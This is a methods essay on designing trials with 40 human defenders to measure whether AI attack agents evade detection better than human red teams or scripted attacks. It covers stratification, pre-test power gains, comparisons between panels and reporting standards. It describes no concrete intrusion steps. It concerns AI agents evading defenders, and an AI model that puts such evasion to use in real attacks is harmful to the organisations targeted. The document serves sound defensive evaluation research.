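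In the second experiment, the control group attacked the network in late 2024 and the group that faced the traps attacked it in early 2025. The trap group got less far into the network, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.0495), and a change in the equipment or in who took part could have contributed to it. Running both conditions over the same weeks and assigning people to them at random would avoid this problem.

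In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) used data from 33 of these attackers and excluded 31, partly because their data were incomplete. Before the attack, participants completed four scales measuring reflective thinking, appetite for risk and resistance to two kinds of misleading wording. All four scales predicted which techniques participants used, but the division they belonged to did not.

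The evidence is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. The number of times people used each technique varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumes. Unless analysts correct for this extra variation, it makes chance patterns look significant, contrary to Kim and colleagues' claim that it makes their tests more cautious. If the test statistics are divided by 3.64 as a rough correction, only reflective thinking and one of the two wording scales remain significant. The study also can't show that skill is unimportant, because it compared just two divisions and examined which techniques people chose, not how well they succeeded.

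GAMBiT is still a useful model for trials with defenders. The researchers took their measurements before the attack, so the attack could not influence them.

### A design with 40 defenders

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI agent is harder to detect than a human red team (professionals hired to attack the network). They recruit 40 working defenders, who form the trial's panel. They also include a scripted attack, a program that carries out the same steps at the same times for everyone. The trial could run as follows:

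1. Each defender takes a short test of security knowledge online.
2. Everyone gets the same time to learn the practice network and its tools.
3. Each defender works alone on a reference attack, which is one fixed, repeatable intrusion that everyone on the panel faces.
4. The researchers combine the two scores with weights they chose in advance, rank the defenders and divide them into three skill bands.
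5. Within each band, a computer randomly assigns defenders to the AI agent, the red team or the scripted attack. The defenders don't learn which one they face.

| Skill band | AI agent | Human red team | Scripted attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Low | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 13 | 40 |

Stratification means sorting people into bands before randomly assigning them. Without it, the AI agent would have about a 30% chance of facing either three or fewer of the 14 strongest defenders or seven or more, which would make it look better or worse than it is.

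The scripted attack has to be a different intrusion from the reference attack, or a third of the panel would see the same attack twice. Each defender needs a separate copy of the network and a fresh run of the agent, because agents differ and the same agent may act differently each time. In a September test that Antipov mentions, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full training attack. Extra runs cost little compared with the defenders' time. Fourteen runs would cost about $2,400 at Zero Energy's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra.

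If one red team attacks all 13 defenders in turn, it will improve with practice, and the results will apply only to that team. Using several red teams would make the comparison fairer, and the researchers could measure the teams' skill with a test like GAMBiT's.

The main outcome could be the share of the attacker's milestones that a defender flags, such as the first stolen password or the first move to another machine. Each defender gets a limited number of flags, so nobody can score well by flagging everything. In the simplest version, defenders flag but don't block, because one early block would end the attack and leave nothing more to measure. A second trial could examine how defenders respond.

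The length of the attack also matters, because an agent that needs 15 hours won't finish within an eight-hour exercise. Researchers can have defenders work in several shifts, or use a smaller network and give every attacker a foothold inside it.

### How much a pre-test saves

Defenders' results will vary widely even within one condition, which makes differences between conditions hard to detect. Analysts can account for some of this variation through covariate adjustment. They predict each defender's outcome from a pre-test score, then compare how far the results in each condition differ from the predictions. If the correlation between the pre-test score and the outcome is ρ, the pre-test explains ρ² of the variance in the outcome and leaves 1 − ρ² unexplained.

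If σ² is the outcome's variance within a condition, the variance of the estimated difference between two conditions with n₁ and n₂ defenders is about

σ² · (1 − ρ²) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Reducing the unexplained variance therefore has the same effect as adding defenders. A trial with a pre-test needs about 40 × (1 − ρ²) defenders to match the precision of a trial with 40 defenders and no pre-test.

| ρ | Variance left unexplained | Defenders needed, adjusting for exact scores | Defenders needed, adjusting for bands only | Smallest difference that 40 defenders would probably reveal |
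|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 0.2 | 96% | 38 | 39 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 30 | 32 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 20 | 24 | 0.8 |

The last column shows how large a difference between two conditions must be for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 40 people in three conditions, the trial is likely to detect only a very large difference. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 defenders per condition, but a pre-test with a ρ of 0.5 would reduce that to about 48.

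Three bands retain about 79% of the variance in a normally distributed score, so using exact scores reduces the number of participants needed by more. Researchers can use the bands to assign people and the exact scores in the analysis. The adjustment loses a little precision, because they have to estimate the relation between pre-test and outcome from the same 40 people. Without stratification, this adds about 3% to the variance, which would cancel most of the 4% gain at ρ = 0.2.

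No study cited here has measured ρ for defenders facing an AI agent, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. For a short knowledge test given to professionals, a ρ of about 0.2 seems reasonable. Such tests predict course grades better than that, but technical knowledge did not significantly predict supervisors' ratings of cyber security staff. For years of experience, ρ would probably be even lower.

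A reference attack resembles the main task much more closely, so it should predict performance better, but chance variation in scores limits how well. Suppose the reference attack has four milestones and a reliability of 0.40, and the main task has 16 and a reliability of 0.73. If both measured exactly the same skill, the correlation between their scores (ρ) would be √(0.40 × 0.73), or 0.54. If the underlying skills correlated at 0.80, ρ would be 0.43. A ρ of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore plausible for a well-made reference attack. Reaching 0.7 would require two long, reliable tasks that measure almost the same skill, so researchers should not plan a trial around that figure.

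The knowledge test adds little when a reference attack is also used. If the test has a correlation of 0.25 with the outcome, the reference attack has one of 0.45, and the two have a correlation of 0.30 with each other, their best combination has a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. Adding the test to the reference attack then lowers the number of defenders needed from 32 to 31. The test is mainly useful for screening volunteers cheaply before they come to the practice network.

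### Comparing panels and drawing conclusions about real teams

Within a single trial, random assignment makes the comparison fair on average even if the pre-test is useless. A useless pre-test takes time without making the result more precise. Comparing two trials is riskier, because nobody assigned defenders at random to one trial or the other.

Suppose panel A scores 0.8 standard deviations higher than panel B on the same reference attack, which has a reliability of 0.50, and ρ is 0.50 within each panel. Panel A's expected lead in the main task is also 0.8, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out in a panel's average. But those errors do weaken the relation between pre-test and outcome within a panel, so the usual adjustment, which multiplies 0.8 by 0.50, gives an expected lead of only 0.4. The analysts would then wrongly attribute the other 0.4 to a difference between the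 agents. Dividing the estimated effect of the pre-test by the pre-test's reliability corrects this, provided that the reliability is known and both panels took the reference attack under the same conditions.

Using the same scripted attack in both trials gives a second check:

| | Scripted attack: milestones flagged | AI agent: milestones flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, facing agent X | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
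| Panel B, facing agent Y | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

Compared with the script, agent X reduces detection more than agent Y does. Agent Y has the lower detection rate in the third column, but it faced panel B, which is also worse at detecting the script. This comparison assumes that a stealthier attacker lowers detection by about the same number of percentage points for strong and weak defenders. With 13 or 14 people in each cell, all four percentages would also be quite uncertain.

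Applying the results to a real security team requires information about that team. If its members took the same pre-tests, researchers could weight each band's result by its share of the team. Suppose defenders in the low, middle and high bands flag 30%, 50% and 70% of the agent's milestones, for an average of about 50% across the panel. If 50% of a company's analysts are in the low band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high band, the expected rate there is 44%. In the design above, each band's result would come from only four or five people, so a single trial would give a very rough estimate.

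Weighting can correct only for what the pre-tests measure. Volunteers on a practice network lack the situated knowledge that company analysts have of their own networks, but the volunteers know when to expect an attack. Volunteers who give up two days may also be unusually keen.

Real analysts can ask each other for help. The researchers could recruit teams instead of individuals, but each team would then count as only one result. Forty people in teams of four would produce ten results, or about three per condition. It would probably be better to test individuals first and then repeat the most important comparison with existing teams.

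### Where pre-tests can fail

Range restriction may make a pre-test less useful among professionals. If ρ is 0.50 in a mixed group, halving the spread of pre-test scores reduces it to about 0.28, and the saving falls from ten defenders to three. But a panel of similar people also produces more similar results. Here, the outcome's variance falls by 19%, and the variance left after adjusting for the pre-test is the same as in the mixed group. The pre-test is therefore less necessary with a uniform panel. The drawback of such a panel is that its results don't show how weaker or stronger defenders would perform. The pre-tests should also be hard enough to distinguish between professionals, unlike the theory questions in Saeed's experiment.

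A reference attack also gives defenders practice, so they know the tools better afterwards and have an idea of what the organisers consider an attack. This affects every condition, so comparisons between conditions remain fair, but the whole panel may do better than people new to the network. Letting everyone practise beforehand leaves less to learn from the reference attack. The researchers should also wait until the end of the trial to tell defenders how they did.

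A more ambitious design would have all 40 defenders face all three attackers in random order, so that each person serves as their own comparison, and would accept that defenders get some practice along the way. If a defender's results against different attackers correlated 0.50, the trial could detect a difference of just under half a standard deviation instead of 1.1. The gain is large, but the design needs three times as many main sessions and three equally difficult networks. Defenders who have faced the AI agent may also look for different signs in later sessions.

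Skill at catching human attackers may also not carry over to AI agents, which can work faster and try many things at once. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes a noisy attack by an agent that existing detection rules caught. Sophos says the same signals can be used to detect human and AI intruders, although the speed differs. This suggests that much of the skill carries over, but an agent that sets off ordinary alerts is easy to catch, and Sophos has a commercial interest because it sells detection software.

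One trial is probably too small to settle the question. If defenders' results on the reference attack correlated 0.50 with detection of the agent among the 14 who faced it, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.81. Researchers would have to use the same reference attack in several trials and combine the data. Until then, uncertainty about ρ does little harm within a randomised trial, but it could lead to a wrong correction when researchers compare panels. Researchers could also replay recorded traffic from an AI attack as a second reference attack. A recording can't react to the defender, but this matters little if defenders only flag suspicious activity.

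If an agent evades everyone, all defenders get the same score and no pre-test can predict who will do better. That would still be an important finding, but with no detections among 14 defenders, the true detection rate could be as high as 23%. Counting milestones reduces the risk of this floor effect, because a defender may notice one step without recognising the whole attack. It also keeps more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so ρ will be higher. Before the trial, the researchers should try the agent on a few people who are not on the panel. If nobody notices anything, they can add a condition with a weaker agent or a smaller budget.

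AI assistants may help some defenders more than others, which further complicates choosing and matching them. Data from Hack The Box, a company that sells cyber security training, suggest how large the differences could be. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest with 958 human-only teams and 120 that used AI agents. Across all active teams, those with AI had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as those without. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.7. Low-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

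In one contest, the best human team solved more challenges than the best team with AI (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*). In a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents (Help Net Security, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

These figures don't show how an AI assistant changes a given team's performance. Teams chose whether to use AI, and the company ranked them by their contest results, which AI had already influenced. A pre-test without AI would have shown whether teams of equal skill did better with it. Another limitation is that the contests tested hacking, not defence.

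Defenders in a trial should use the same assistant, or none, in both the reference attack and the main task. Suppose they use an assistant only in the main task, and their skill without it correlates only 0.60 with their skill with it. The correlation between their scores on the reference attack and the main task (ρ) would then be 0.30 instead of 0.50, and the trial would need 36 defenders instead of 30. Allowing assistants is more realistic for trials meant to represent current security teams, but researchers then have to keep the assistant's version fixed, because an update halfway through would change the defenders' skill.

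### What to report about the defenders

Reports on AI models sometimes claim that a model scores above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports. Those that compare AI with people have to describe who the people were, how the testers recruited them, how they performed, how their test differed from the AI's and how the testers got them to perform at their best. The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber security.

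In a trial of an attack agent, the humans are the agent's opponents and directly affect its score, so readers need even more detail about them. Researchers should report:

- **Recruitment:** where they found the defenders, what they paid them, the entry requirements, and how many people remained at each stage.
- **Background:** current job, years in that kind of work, certifications, and any earlier contact with the practice network or its builders.
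- **Pre-tests:** the average and spread of scores in each condition, the reliability of each test, the version of the reference attack, and the correlation of each score with the outcome, with a confidence interval.
- **Assignment:** how they formed the bands, how they assigned people within them, and who dropped out afterwards.
- **Working conditions:** time to learn the network, length of the session, whether people worked alone, what they knew about the coming attack, and which tools and AI assistants they used.
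- **Results:** milestones flagged, false alarms and detection times for each condition and band, with the uncertainty of each figure.

STREAM also covers the AI side, including the exact model version, the active safeguards and the number of runs. For attack agents, researchers should also report how far the agent gets when nobody is defending. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the defenders would have had anything to detect. STREAM also asks developers to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered these in advance. In a trial with defenders, the plan registered in advance should also specify how to weight the pre-tests and make the adjustment, because analysts who try several versions can pick the one that favours their agent.

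Publishing the reference attack in full would spoil it for later trials, since future defenders could study it. For information that is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and include that body's statement in their report. The same body could keep the reference attack, lend it to other research groups and confirm that two panels faced the same intrusion.
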